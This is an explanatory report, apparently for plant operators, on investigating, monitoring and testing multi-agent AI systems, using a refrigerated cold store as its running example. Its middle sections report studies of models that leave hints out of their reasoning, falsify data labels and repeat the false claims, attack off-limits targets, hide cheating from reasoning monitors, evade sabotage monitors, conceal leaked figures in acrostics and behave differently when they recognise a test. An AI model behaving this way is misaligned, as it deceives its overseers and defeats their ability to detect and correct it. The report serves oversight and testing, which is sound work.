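Two newer methods do considerably better. In *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model maps which steps depended on which others and picks a suspected faulty step. A second model then considers how correcting nearby steps might have changed the outcome. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that works backwards from the visible failure. It records where each error began, spread or was corrected, and separately looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves. It then chooses among at most four candidate steps by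 judging whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure.

Both teams used the logs that Zhang and colleagues had collected:

| Method | Right step, short logs | Right step, long logs | Right agent, short logs | Right agent, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19% | 4% | 29% | 12% |
| Zhang and colleagues, whole log at once | 13% | 4% | 53% | 54% |
| Zhang and colleagues, one step at a time | 20% | 8% | 31% | 34% |
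| Wang and colleagues, average of six models | 45% | 21% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Liao and colleagues | 50% | 33% | 67% | 74% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the teams used different models and Liao and colleagues did not test their method against that of Wang and colleagues. The methods also differ in the information they use. Wang and colleagues describe comparing each imagined outcome with the correct answer to the task, whereas Liao and colleagues withhold that answer. This may matter little for a plant, since the operator usually knows the correct outcome, which here was for the compressors to keep running.

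With only 58 long logs, small differences in accuracy are weak evidence that one method is better than another. Liao and colleagues report a gain of 3.45 percentage points, or two logs, over the previous best method in their comparison. Their results also depend on the model. With three newer open-weight models in place of GPT-4o, their method identified the faulty step in 25% to 29% of the long logs.

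These tools can suggest where an investigator should look first. They are not accurate enough to justify restarting a plant after changing only the step they name, since even the best one is wrong two times in three on long logs. Wang and colleagues say that their method should assist human analysis, not assign accountability. The logs also come from systems where only one agent acts at a time, while agents in a plant may act simultaneously.

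### Whether there is a single faulty step

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that the low scores in earlier work come largely from the assumption that each failure has one correct explanation. Three experts independently reviewed 289 logs and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. All three agreed on only 16% of the steps that at least one expert marked. Two agreed on 28%, and the remaining 56% were each marked by just one expert.

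In and colleagues then had language models do the same task several times, and ranked the steps by how often the models marked them. They scored each ranking from 0 to 1 by how closely it matched the experts' ranking. On logs from the hand-designed system, the best single model scored 0.44, compared with 0.13 for a random ranking. Combining models from different developers raised the score to about 0.50, so an operator may do better to use several models than to run one repeatedly.

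Disagreement between experts does not prove that a failure had several causes, because some may have missed a mistake or applied a stricter standard. Experts are also more likely to disagree when they mark every questionable step than when they choose one decisive error. But Zhang and colleagues had their experts discuss each doubtful case until they agreed, which produces a single answer even when there isn't one. Both teams' experts chose their labels by reading the logs, and neither team reran the systems to see whether correcting a step would have prevented the failure.

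The cold store shows why the definition matters. Either leaving the valves open or leaving the extra compressors off would have prevented the shutdown. If both actions count as mistakes, choosing the earliest one means blaming the maintenance agent, whose action was safe for two hours. But both agents followed their instructions, so strictly speaking neither made a mistake and there was no decisive error.

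A simulator of the plant could test such explanations by rerunning the morning, once without the valve closure and once without the extra compressors. This would show that the shutdown required both. Each version would need many runs because the agents may not make the same choices every time, and Liao and colleagues note that methods based on repeated runs require a lot of computing.

The operator should not have to wait for such an analysis to decide who must fix the problem. Reid and colleagues suggest assigning accountability in advance to roles such as the system's owner. In the cold store, one person could be responsible for how maintenance and scheduling affect each other, whichever agent an investigator later blames.

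### Storage, privacy and trade secrets

Storing the log is cheap for a system as small as the cold store's. If each of the three agents calls its model once a minute, and each call involves 40 kilobytes of text (about 7,000 words), the log grows by about 170 megabytes a day, or 63 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary disk. Reading the log takes much more work than storing it, as the experts' 27 minutes per failure and the computing needed for the Hugging Face investigation suggest.

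Chan and colleagues propose matching the level of detail in logs to the risk, from brief summaries to a full record of everything an agent does. They also point out that logs may have to be kept long after an agent stops running, because some harm appears only then. The cold store's owners could delete the agents' routine messages after a year and keep commands and sensor readings for the life of the equipment.

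Detailed logs also contain information about people. The cold store's records would show when each technician arrived, how long a repair took and what the supervisor wrote to the agents. Data protection law may restrict how the owners use them. Chan and colleagues recommend limiting the detail and the number of records that each reader can see. Most staff could work with summaries, while an investigator with a good reason could get names.

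Deleting personal data can conflict with hash chaining, because removing a name from an old entry breaks the chain. The operator can avoid this by storing personal details in a separate file, combining them with a random number, and putting only the hash of the combination in the chained log. It can then delete the details and the random number without disturbing the chain. The random number prevents anyone from recovering a name by hashing every staff member's name and comparing the results with the log.

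Business customers often don't want a vendor to keep their data, which may include trade secrets. By 2024, some vendors offered contracts under which they stored no inputs or outputs, or deleted them after a short time (72 hours in Google's case). Such a contract protects the operator's information, but the vendor then cannot supply a missing record after an accident, so the operator's own log may be the only one.

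A supplier that runs the agent for the operator may want to hide its instructions and the messages between its internal agents. The operator could accept this if the supplier sends it a hash of each hidden record when the recorded event occurs, and shows the records to an independent investigator after an accident. The investigator can then use the hashes to check that the supplier has not changed the records. The operator has to agree on these terms with the supplier before buying the system, although the law may require some records regardless of the contract.

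## Explanations: what agents' stated reasoning and model internals reveal

The cold store's log shows that the scheduling agent started two compressors without checking the condensers, but not why. An operator who wants the reason may come across three things that people call explanations. Before acting, the model may write out its reasoning, for instance that power is cheap and the pressure is normal. After the shutdown, the supervisor can ask the agent why it started the compressors, and the model will write a justification. A researcher with access to the model's weights can measure the activity inside the network while it processes the readings.

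Reasoning text can influence the command that follows it, because the model's earlier words are part of the input for its next ones. A justification written after the command cannot have influenced it, and the model may no longer have the original reasoning in its context when it writes one. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* gives an example of a multi-step conversation in which each step's inputs and outputs carry over to the next, but its reasoning does not. OpenAI advises customers to pass the reasoning back during a series of tool calls, so this loss can be avoided within a task. An agent asked about an earlier task may still have no more information about its reasons than a person reading the log.

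### What a vendor's customer receives

An operator that buys access to a model can always ask for a justification. It normally gets the reasoning only as a summary, and gets no measurement of internal activity at all. The main vendors' documentation describes similar arrangements:

| Vendor | Form of the full reasoning | Readable text |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Encrypted copy | Summary, off by default on newer models |
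| OpenAI | Encrypted copy, on request | Summary, off by default |
| Google | Encrypted signature | Abbreviated summary, sometimes empty |

Anthropic's *Thinking* says that no setting returns the raw text of a model's reasoning, and that a different model writes the summary customers receive. Several of the company's models may also refuse requests to include their internal reasoning in the answer. Anthropic says that summaries keep the key ideas while preventing misuse. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, whereas the Claude 4 models return a summary.

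Product descriptions can be misleading about whether operators see a model's full reasoning or only a summary. Google Cloud's *Thinking* first describes the company's web console as showing the "full thinking process", but later calls what it shows a summary. Google's *Gemini thinking* adds that the summary may be empty, for example if the model did little reasoning. A fault can also leave summaries empty. In *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a respondent confirmed that three GPT-5 models were returning empty summaries at one setting. An operator that relies on summaries should therefore have an alarm for when they stop arriving.

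A model that summarizes an agent's reasoning can also leave something out, and experiments on raw reasoning do not measure how often that happens. An operator can avoid this problem by using an open-weight model. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to return raw reasoning from the company's downloadable models, which its hosted models do not offer. An operator that prefers a hosted model could store the encrypted copies of its reasoning and, before purchase, ask the vendor to agree to decrypt them after an accident.

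### Hints that models use without mentioning them

Even a model's raw reasoning text may omit what determined its answer. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it includes the considerations that led to the answer. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at a particular answer. The hints took six forms, such as a remark that a professor favoured the answer, or a note in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint.

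Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The texts that left it out tended to be longer than the others, so a lack of space was not the reason. Both models date from early 2025. Following a hint takes no working out, so the result is weaker evidence about tasks that require many steps. But it does apply to a common worry in a plant, that an agent acts on one piece of information and justifies the action with another.

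Newer models still have this problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which documents safety tests of the company's flagship model, reports similar experiments. In one set of health questions, researchers changed a detail of the question and checked whether a reader could detect its influence. The change shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent argument for them. Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so what a model tells the user can disclose more than its reasoning does.

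Agents can also repeat an earlier falsehood when they justify their work. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When asked about the work afterwards, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction. Astra falsified labels rarely, but an investigator would most need an honest answer in those cases.

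### Why the text is still worth monitoring

A model's stated reasoning can be useful even when it is incomplete, just as an employee's notes may omit half of their motives and still reveal a plan to skip an inspection. Monitorability is the extent to which someone can detect a particular kind of behaviour by reading a model's reasoning or watching its actions.

OpenAI measures monitorability by having one model judge another's behavior. This monitor sees the reasoning alone, the actions and outputs alone, or everything. Its score depends on the share of bad cases it catches and the share of harmless cases it leaves alone, so a monitor that flags everything gets no credit. Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors limited to actions. Actions often look the same whether a model is making an honest mistake or underperforming on purpose.

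The best argument for monitoring is that when a model cannot solve a task without writing out intermediate steps, those steps have to appear somewhere. In one example from the system card, Astra was asked to solve a multi-step physics problem while alternating capital and small letters in its reasoning. It followed the instruction, but the calculation was still readable. In another, Astra was asked to identify an official from a nickname while thinking about something else. It described sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer, but this task only required recall. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text.

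This protection depends on how many dangerous actions need written reasoning, and that number is shrinking. Astra can do far more without reasoning text than earlier models could. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. Starting a compressor because power is cheap is a short decision, closer to the nickname than to the physics problem. Monitoring is more likely to catch an agent that plans a way around a lockout over many steps.

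A monitor also has to compare an agent's reasoning with what it does next, because an agent can state a constraint and then violate it. The Institute tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity tests where some targets were off limits. In a subset of runs chosen because they were likely to provoke a violation, Astra always considered in its reasoning what was in scope, yet it often attacked targets outside it.

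### What training against a monitor does

The obvious response to a bad plan in a model's reasoning is to penalise it during training. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). The model they were training to program had found ways to pass the tests without doing the work, and it often stated this in its reasoning. A weaker model could catch much of the cheating by reading that reasoning.

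When Baker and colleagues made the monitor's assessment part of the model's reward, cheating fell at first. With more training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it in its reasoning, so the monitor could no longer detect it. They recommend not putting such pressure on the reasoning, even if the model behaves somewhat worse as a result, so that the reasoning remains useful as evidence.

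Operators rarely train models, but they can create a milder version of the same pressure. Suppose the cold store's owners rewrite an agent's instructions whenever a monitor flags its reasoning, and keep the wording that produces the fewest alarms. The agent may then make better decisions, or it may only write reasoning that sets off fewer alarms. To tell which, the owners would need to judge the instructions by information the monitor does not receive, such as how often the agent's commands conflict with the state of the plant.

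### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Most of the difference came from Astra's written reasoning being shorter, sometimes empty or nearly so, and leaving out the evidence a monitor needs. When Astra wrote more, the gap mostly closed, except on health questions and in a test of destructive actions.

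Astra was also far better than its predecessors at shaping its reasoning when instructed to. In reasoning texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words), it followed the researchers' instructions about wording or style in 60.9% of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% of cases, and the older GPT-5.5 in only 1.7%. A model that can control its reasoning could in principle tailor it to the monitor. In one test, telling Astra about a monitor was enough to make it cut its reasoning short.

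In another test, OpenAI told Astra to secretly sabotage the company's systems while doing ordinary programming. Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading monitors that read only its reasoning. Monitors that could see its actions did significantly better, and a sensitive monitor with access to everything caught nearly all of the sabotage. Reasoning was therefore more informative than actions only when the model had not been asked to hide anything. An operator that receives only summaries of the reasoning still has its own complete record of commands, which is the kind of evidence that worked better against deliberate evasion in this test.

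OpenAI stresses that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade, and that Astra otherwise behaves better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 programming tasks, the company's monitor flagged 34 serious violations by Astra and 73 by Sol. But the monitor relies on the models' reasoning as well as their actions, and Astra's reasoning provides less evidence. Some of the improvement could therefore be a decline in detection, and the two figures alone don't show how much.

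The kind of pressure Baker and colleagues studied does not seem to be the cause. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the content of the reasoning, but it is still investigating. It has found that during training the model became better able to control its reasoning and to do without it. If that link holds, monitorability may decline as a side effect of making models more capable, even at companies that try to preserve it. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper calling this form of oversight valuable but "fragile".

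Some outside experts are more worried about where model design is heading. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, networks that pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more work before writing a word. The experts feared that other companies would take the technique further, until no readable steps remained. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability. OpenAI is quite confident that the architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) nevertheless concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the reasoning.

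### When the decision belongs to no single agent

When several agents are involved, even perfectly faithful reasoning can leave out the cause of a failure. Each agent's text covers only its own command, so neither text in the cold store would mention the combination that caused the shutdown. A monitor could look for such conflicts by reading both texts together with the state of the plant, but it would need access to both and would have to take the nine o'clock text into account at eleven. If the electricity company ran one of the agents, the operator might not receive even a summary of its reasoning.

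The messages between agents may also drift until people can no longer read them. Reid and colleagues list this drift among the risks of multi-agent systems, along with agents that coordinate through hidden messages. They also warn that some methods of oversight depend on properties of current models that may not last. Drift can happen without any intention to deceive. If developers train agents together and reward them for finishing quickly, abbreviations that the agents interpret correctly will save time, even if a technician cannot follow them.

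Models can already hide messages in their output. In one of OpenAI's tests, models were told to leak confidential figures while writing a conference report. GPT-5.6 Sol concealed the numbers in acrostics, captions and image data, while Astra mostly put them in encoded comments that were easy to spot. This is consistent with the finding that Astra cannot hide its reasoning, because concealing a finished number in a text is much easier than carrying out a long calculation there. Since the models were following instructions, the test does not show how often agents hide messages in ordinary work.

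### Readable handoffs and their limits

One way to limit drift is to make agents pass on tasks and information through a form with fixed fields instead of free text. In the cold store, the maintenance agent could complete one whenever it takes equipment out of service:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Equipment | Condenser 2 |
| State | Out of service, both valves closed |
| Ends when | Both valves are open again |
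| Safe only while | At most one compressor runs |
| Not checked | Planned compressor starts |

A person can read this form in seconds. Software can reject a form with a missing field or an unknown piece of equipment, and compare the stated valve positions with the switches on the valves. The last field may be the most useful, because it forces the agent to list what it has not considered. If the scheduling agent had been required to read all open forms before starting a compressor, it would have found the condition that its own instructions lacked.

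Fixed fields also leave less room for hidden content. A form with five fields and eight permitted values for each allows 32,768 different messages (8⁵). Most of them would be false, which a check against the plant could reveal. A 100-word note whose writer can choose between two synonyms for every word allows 2¹⁰⁰ versions, or about 10³⁰, all of which read normally.

However, a form can convey only what its designers thought to ask about. If it had no field for conditions, the maintenance agent could complete it correctly and the shutdown would still happen. Designers may add a free-text field for anything unexpected, but that again allows drift and concealment. As with any other stated reasoning, a model may fill a "Reason" field with a plausible argument that had no influence on the command. Operators should therefore prefer fields they can check with an instrument. They can test the free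 text by having another model reword it before delivery. If the agents then do noticeably worse, the original wording conveyed something beyond its ordinary meaning.

### Reading activity inside the model

Interpretability research tries to avoid the weaknesses of written explanations by examining the network directly. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) presents a method called the Jacobian lens. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces the work by comparing it with the small part of human brain activity that people can put into words.

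A language model processes text one token at a time. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called a vector, which successive layers of the network update. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every token it might produce next. The vectors in the middle layers hold intermediate results, which are hard to read because they are not yet in a form that the final conversion can use.

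The lens estimates what a middle vector would lead the model to say. The researchers calculated how a small change in the vector at one layer alters the final vectors, both for the current token and for later ones. They averaged this effect over a thousand texts, which gives one matrix J for each layer:

J = average of (∂h_final / ∂h_layer)

Here h_layer is the vector at that layer and h_final is a vector after the last layer. Multiplying a middle vector by J and applying the model's usual conversion to words produces a ranked list. Because of the averaging, the list reflects the words the vector tends to make the model output across many situations, not just those the model is about to output in this one.

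Some of these words appear in neither the input nor the output. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done". On other inputs, it showed that the model had noticed a bug in a program, or had recognised search results as an attempt to plant false instructions. In a model that the researchers had trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". During some safety tests it showed "fake" and "fictional", and when the researchers removed the corresponding activity, the model could behave worse. An operator relying on such tests would have judged the model too favourably.

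Gurnee and colleagues say the lens captures the underlying structure only approximately and incompletely. It mainly finds concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the network. The lens cannot read most of what the model represents. When the part it can read is suppressed, a model can still write fluently and make many automatic inferences, although it struggles with complex reasoning. A quick decision might therefore barely show in the lens's output. That output is also only a list of words, so "pressure" near the top would not show whether the model took the pressure to be high, low or irrelevant.

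To use the lens, a researcher needs the model's weights and internal vectors. For commercial models, generally only the vendor's staff and people they admit have this access. Outside testers do not always get even the raw reasoning. Apollo, for example, could read Astra's for only two of its three days of testing. An operator with an open-weight model can apply the lens on its own, and the website Neuronpedia offers readings for some of these models. The operator would need specialists to interpret the readings, and nobody has shown that such readings can predict dangerous commands in a plant.

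### How much weight a safety decision can place on them

Reasoning text is much better evidence that something is wrong than that all is well. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 commands are dangerous, that the reasoning reveals a quarter of these (roughly the rate at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints), and that a monitor reading it also flags 1% of the safe commands by mistake. The monitor will flag 1,024 commands, of which 25 are dangerous. That is one in 41, about 24 times the original rate of one in 1,000. Among the commands it does not flag, 75 are dangerous, or about one in 1,320, which is only slightly below the original rate.

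An operator can therefore reasonably use a flag to delay a command or call a supervisor, provided that waiting is safe. It should not skip a check that a command would otherwise need because the agent's reasoning text looks unremarkable. Summaries are even weaker grounds for skipping a check, since the operator does not know what they leave out. The operator should also measure the monitor again with each new version of the model, because the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra shows how quickly the results can go out of date.

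An agent's justification deserves less weight. It can point the investigator to something to check in the records, such as a sensor reading or an instruction that the agent says it followed. If nothing in the records supports the justification, it should not count as a reason to restart the equipment.

Measurements of internal activity could eventually support stronger conclusions, because they do not depend on what the model writes. For now, they are most useful to vendors looking for hidden problems before release. A vendor's report that its researchers looked for signs of deception and found none is useful, but it concerns the model in general, so the cold store's owners cannot use it to determine whether three compressors may run on one condenser.

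## Tests: trying the whole system, and its human supervisors, before use

The cold store's owners can find out, without understanding the model, what happens when three compressors run on one condenser. They can let the agents run a simulated plant, then close a condenser themselves and record the pressure. In a black-box test like this, the tester supplies inputs and checks the results without examining the computation in between.

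The test has to include all three agents, because each would pass if tested alone. Reid and colleagues add that failures in how agents interact often take time to develop, so a single question and answer rarely exposes them. The owners should connect the agents exactly as they intend to use them, with the same models, instructions, tools and message links, and let them run for many rounds.

Testing single agents first is still worthwhile, because it takes few resources and later agents repair few early mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a chain with a planner, an executor and a critic. In that study, a flawed plan was the strongest single predictor of failure, and the other two agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them.

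A tester also needs a definition of correct behaviour, which agent systems often lack. *FLARE* (2026), a paper on a method for testing multi-agent systems, notes that the description of what each agent should do is usually scattered across prompts, code comments and configuration files. Testing is easier in one respect when the agents control machinery, because a plant's pressure limit applies whatever their instructions contain. The tester can therefore judge a run by the state of the plant.

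### From a small simulation to limited authority

Reid and colleagues recommend testing in four stages, so that possible harm grows only as evidence accumulates: simplified simulations, realistic tests in isolation, closely supervised pilots, and full use with monitoring. The companies say the agents at the Fadhili gas plant also moved from a simulator to the plant in steps. For equipment that can injure someone, the operator can use more stages. The criteria below are examples for the cold store, and another plant would need its own.

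| Stage | What it can reveal | Criterion for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with two agents | Rules that conflict, such as those for closing a condenser and starting compressors | Pressure stays below the limit in 300 runs of each hazardous pair of actions |
| Simulation with all agents | Overload, loops, and errors that build up over weeks | The simulated cutout never acts in 300 simulated months |
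| Real controllers, simulated plant | Wrong units, slow responses, lost connections | Controllers carry out or clearly reject every command, and hold safe settings if the agents stop responding |
| Shadow mode | Events and readings that the simulator left out | No unsafe command in three months that include at least 30 repairs |
| Advice only | Whether staff recognise bad advice | Staff reject at least 27 of 30 deliberately bad proposals |
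| Limited authority | How the plant and the agents respond to real commands | Six months without a rescue by staff or the cutout, before the agents receive one more permission |

Testing two agents first makes failures easier to understand. With all the agents running, there are so many possible combinations that testers can only sample them. No simulator matches a plant exactly, so Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor, which should be larger the less the tester trusts the simulator. If 2 runs in 1,000 fail and the factor is 5, the tester would expect 1 in 100 to fail in use. If no run fails, the multiplied rate is still zero, so the tester should instead apply the factor to the highest failure rate that is still plausible after that many clean runs.

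Hardware-in-the-loop testing, which connects real controllers to a simulated plant, exposes faults in the equipment between the agents and the machines. For example, an agent might send a pressure setting of 160, meaning pounds per square inch, to a controller that expects bar. A software-only simulation could miss this error if its programmers had used the same unit throughout.

In shadow mode, the agents receive live data from the plant, and a recorder stores their commands without carrying them out while staff continue to run the plant. This exposes the agents to real noise and interruptions at little risk, but the plant doesn't respond to their commands. If the scheduling agent orders a compressor to start, the next reading shows it still stopped, and the agent may repeat the command or report a broken motor. Testers can avoid this by resetting the agent to the actual state of the plant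 after each decision, but then they can't see how it behaves over a longer sequence of decisions.

Shadow mode could also fail to reveal the clash between the two agents. The maintenance agent's command to close the condenser would have no effect, so the condenser would still be open at eleven and starting the compressors would look safe. Testers would see the problem only if staff had closed a condenser for their own repair, which is why the criterion requires 30 repairs. *From Detection to Action* (2026), a study of agents that help process plants recover from faults, examines them in open-loop and closed-loop control. Shadow mode is open-loop because the agents' commands do not affect later readings, and only closed-loop tests can show how agents respond to the consequences of their own actions.

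When agents first give advice or control a few machines, staff watch them closely. Reid and colleagues warn that this supervision can hide coordination faults until the staff step back. Developers of driverless cars had a similar problem, because a trained person sat behind the wheel during tests. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) describes how developers analysed each intervention to judge whether the car would have crashed without it. The cold store's owners can do the same by starting the simulator from the moment a supervisor stepped in and letting the agents continue. They should count a simulated shutdown as a failure, even though the real plant came to no harm.

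Some plants may never remove the check on each command. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents suggest how to recover from a fault. A separate program, which may use a simulation, would check every suggestion before the plant acts on it.

### Breaking things on purpose

Waiting for faults to happen by themselves would take too long, so testers use fault injection. They deliberately break a part, message or sensor reading and observe whether the system contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) pairs each injected fault with an expected response. If an agent does not answer, for example, the coordinating agent should try again and then escalate. Writing the response down in advance makes it harder for testers to accept whatever happens. For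 the cold store, the list might include:

| Place | Injected fault | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Handoff | The form for condenser 2 arrives without the condition "at most one compressor" | The scheduling agent asks for the condition and starts nothing |
| Memory | A stored note wrongly lists condenser 2 as back in service | The agent reads the valve switches before relying on the note |
| Tool | A start command reports an error, although the compressor has started | The agent checks the motor before sending the command again |
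| Sensor | The pressure reading slowly becomes too low | The agents report a suspect sensor and start no more compressors |

Missing information at a handoff is especially hard to notice. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran more than 29,000 trials in which a program could intercept messages between agents and drop, delay, duplicate or alter them. Of the 15,882 faults that reached their target, 80% ended in a failed task. About 21% of the failures with complete detection records gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. That share rose to 76% when a message had lost part of its content, because the remainder still looked like a valid message.

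The arrangement of the agents mattered much more than the model. With communication faults, a flat arrangement completed 53% of tasks, while a chain and a hierarchy each completed about 3%. The flat arrangement did better mainly because an agent could often get the missing evidence by another route. In matched trials, switching to the flat arrangement fixed 19% to 27% of the runs that had failed, whereas changing the model fixed at most 4.5%. In the cold store, this is a reason to let the scheduling agent read the valve switches directly as well as receive messages about them. A second route does not help if the same fault affects both routes, as when two reports rely on one bad sensor.

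*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) reports a similar result for tools. Faults, most of them permanent, reduced the average task-completion score from 8.1 to 3.2 out of 10. A model with 120 billion parameters kept no larger a share of its normal score than one with 20 billion. The comparison covers only two models from one family, but it gives operators a reason to repeat fault tests after moving to a stronger model instead of assuming it will handle faults better.

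False memories are worth testing for because several agents may rely on them. Reid and colleagues describe a public experiment, AI Village, in which one agent invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a matching name. Four agents then took the file as proof that the list existed and searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Software for injecting such faults is still limited. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can disturb messages, model calls and tool calls, and it records matching traces with and without the fault, but it does not yet cover memory, so an operator may have to plant a false note by hand.

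### A test with a drifting pressure sensor

A drifting sensor defeated every model in RISE's simulated kiln, and the cold store would be vulnerable to the same fault. Suppose that the controllers adjust the condenser fans to hold the pressure at 11 bar, and that they share a sensor with the agents. The tester makes this sensor's reading drift downwards by 0.1 bar an hour. The controllers respond by slowing the fans until the reading returns to 11 bar, so the true pressure rises while the reading stays the same:

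| Hours of drift | Reading | True pressure | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 bar | 11 bar | Normal operation |
| 5 | 11 bar | 11.5 bar | The agents report the sensor as suspect |
| 20 | 11 bar | 13 bar | The test ends in failure if true pressure gets this high |
| 50 | 11 bar | 16 bar | The cutout stops the compressors |

The simulator must give the agents other data to check the reading against. The cutout's separate sensor would show 11.5 bar after five hours, the fans would run slower than the weather justified, and the compressors would use more power. The monitoring agent should detect the disagreement and report it without assuming which sensor is wrong. The scheduling agent should not start any more compressors, and the maintenance agent should order a calibration and leave both condensers open. The supervisor should receive one clear alarm and set the fans to full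 speed.

The plant normally runs at 11 bar, 5 bar below the cutout's limit, so containment can be measured as the share of that margin the fault uses up. If the true pressure peaks at 11.5 bar, the fault has used 10%. To pass, the agents must keep this share below 40% in each of 60 runs. If the cutout stops the compressors, the equipment is safe, but the agents have failed the test. The tester should also run the plant without drift to count false alarms, and repeat the test with the cutout's sensor drifting instead.

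A more sensitive alarm catches more faults but also raises more false alarms. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) describes a monitoring agent that looks for a fault when performance moves more than two standard deviations from its normal level. For a single measurement with ordinary random noise, about one reading in 20 would cross that threshold by chance, which is about 65 a day at one reading a minute. The cold store's alarm could sound only when the two sensors differ by at least 0.5 bar for ten minutes. An alarm based on the pressure reading alone would never sound in this test, because that reading does not change.

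### Repeated runs and AI graders

One successful run is weak evidence, because the same agents may act differently the next time they start from the same state. If none of n independent runs fails, the tester can be 95% confident that the chance of failure per run is below about 3/n. The 60 runs of the sensor test therefore support a limit of 5%, and 300 runs support a limit of 1%. A run counts only if the fault occurred. Zhou and colleagues excluded runs that ended before the fault reached its target.

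*How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) illustrates a common test design. For each of 218 tasks, researchers ran the agent 8 to 13 times normally and 15 to 25 times with a small random error in the model's weights. The normal runs show how often the agent fails without the error. This many runs per task is enough to compare average results across many tasks. But if an agent handled one dangerous situation 20 times without failing, its true failure rate in that situation could still plausibly be 14%. Reid and colleagues also suggest rewording the agents' instructions without changing their meaning, to see whether the results depend on trivial details.

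Nobody can read thousands of runs, so testers often use another language model as a grader, but the grader may share the agents' errors. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues that compared more than 350 models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If 50 of 1,000 runs contain a mistake and the grader makes the same mistake in 30 of them, the report will show a failure rate of 2% when the true rate is 5%.

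The tester doesn't need such a grader to check the pressure, because the simulator can compare the true value with the limit. A grader may still help judge whether an alarm message is clear. People should mark a sample of the same messages, including some the grader passed, because any errors it missed will be among those it passed. They should repeat this check whenever the grader, the agents' model or the arrangement of the agents changes.

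### Models that recognise a test

Even a correctly graded run may mislead if the model behaves differently when its input looks like a test. Anthropic's experiments with the Jacobian lens showed that this can happen. It matters even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone, because tests may contain cues that ordinary work lacks, and those cues may change the output.

A simulated cold store could have many cues that it is not a real plant. Its sensors may be free of noise, its technicians may always arrive on time, and it may have more faults in a week than a real plant has in a year. Testers can make the simulation less distinctive by replaying recorded sensor data, using the plant's real names and message formats, and leaving long uneventful periods between faults. They can also give the agents the same situation in the simulator and in shadow mode and compare the commands. A consistent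 difference would be a reason to distrust the simulated results, whether it arose because the agents recognized the simulation or because the simulator was inaccurate. Similar commands would be reassuring, but shadow mode also has cues, such as compressors that never respond to the agents' commands.

### How much a clean record proves

An operator can also run the system and count the hours without a dangerous failure. Suppose that failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is then:

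P(no failures) = e^(−λn)

The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time. Setting the probability to 0.05 gives λ = −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000 hours, the operator needs 300,000 failure-free hours:

| Rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time at one plant | Time at 20 plants |
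|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 6 days |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 2 months |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 1.7 years |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 170 years |

A single failure during the test raises the requirement for one in 100,000 hours to about 474,000 hours, or 54 years at one plant.

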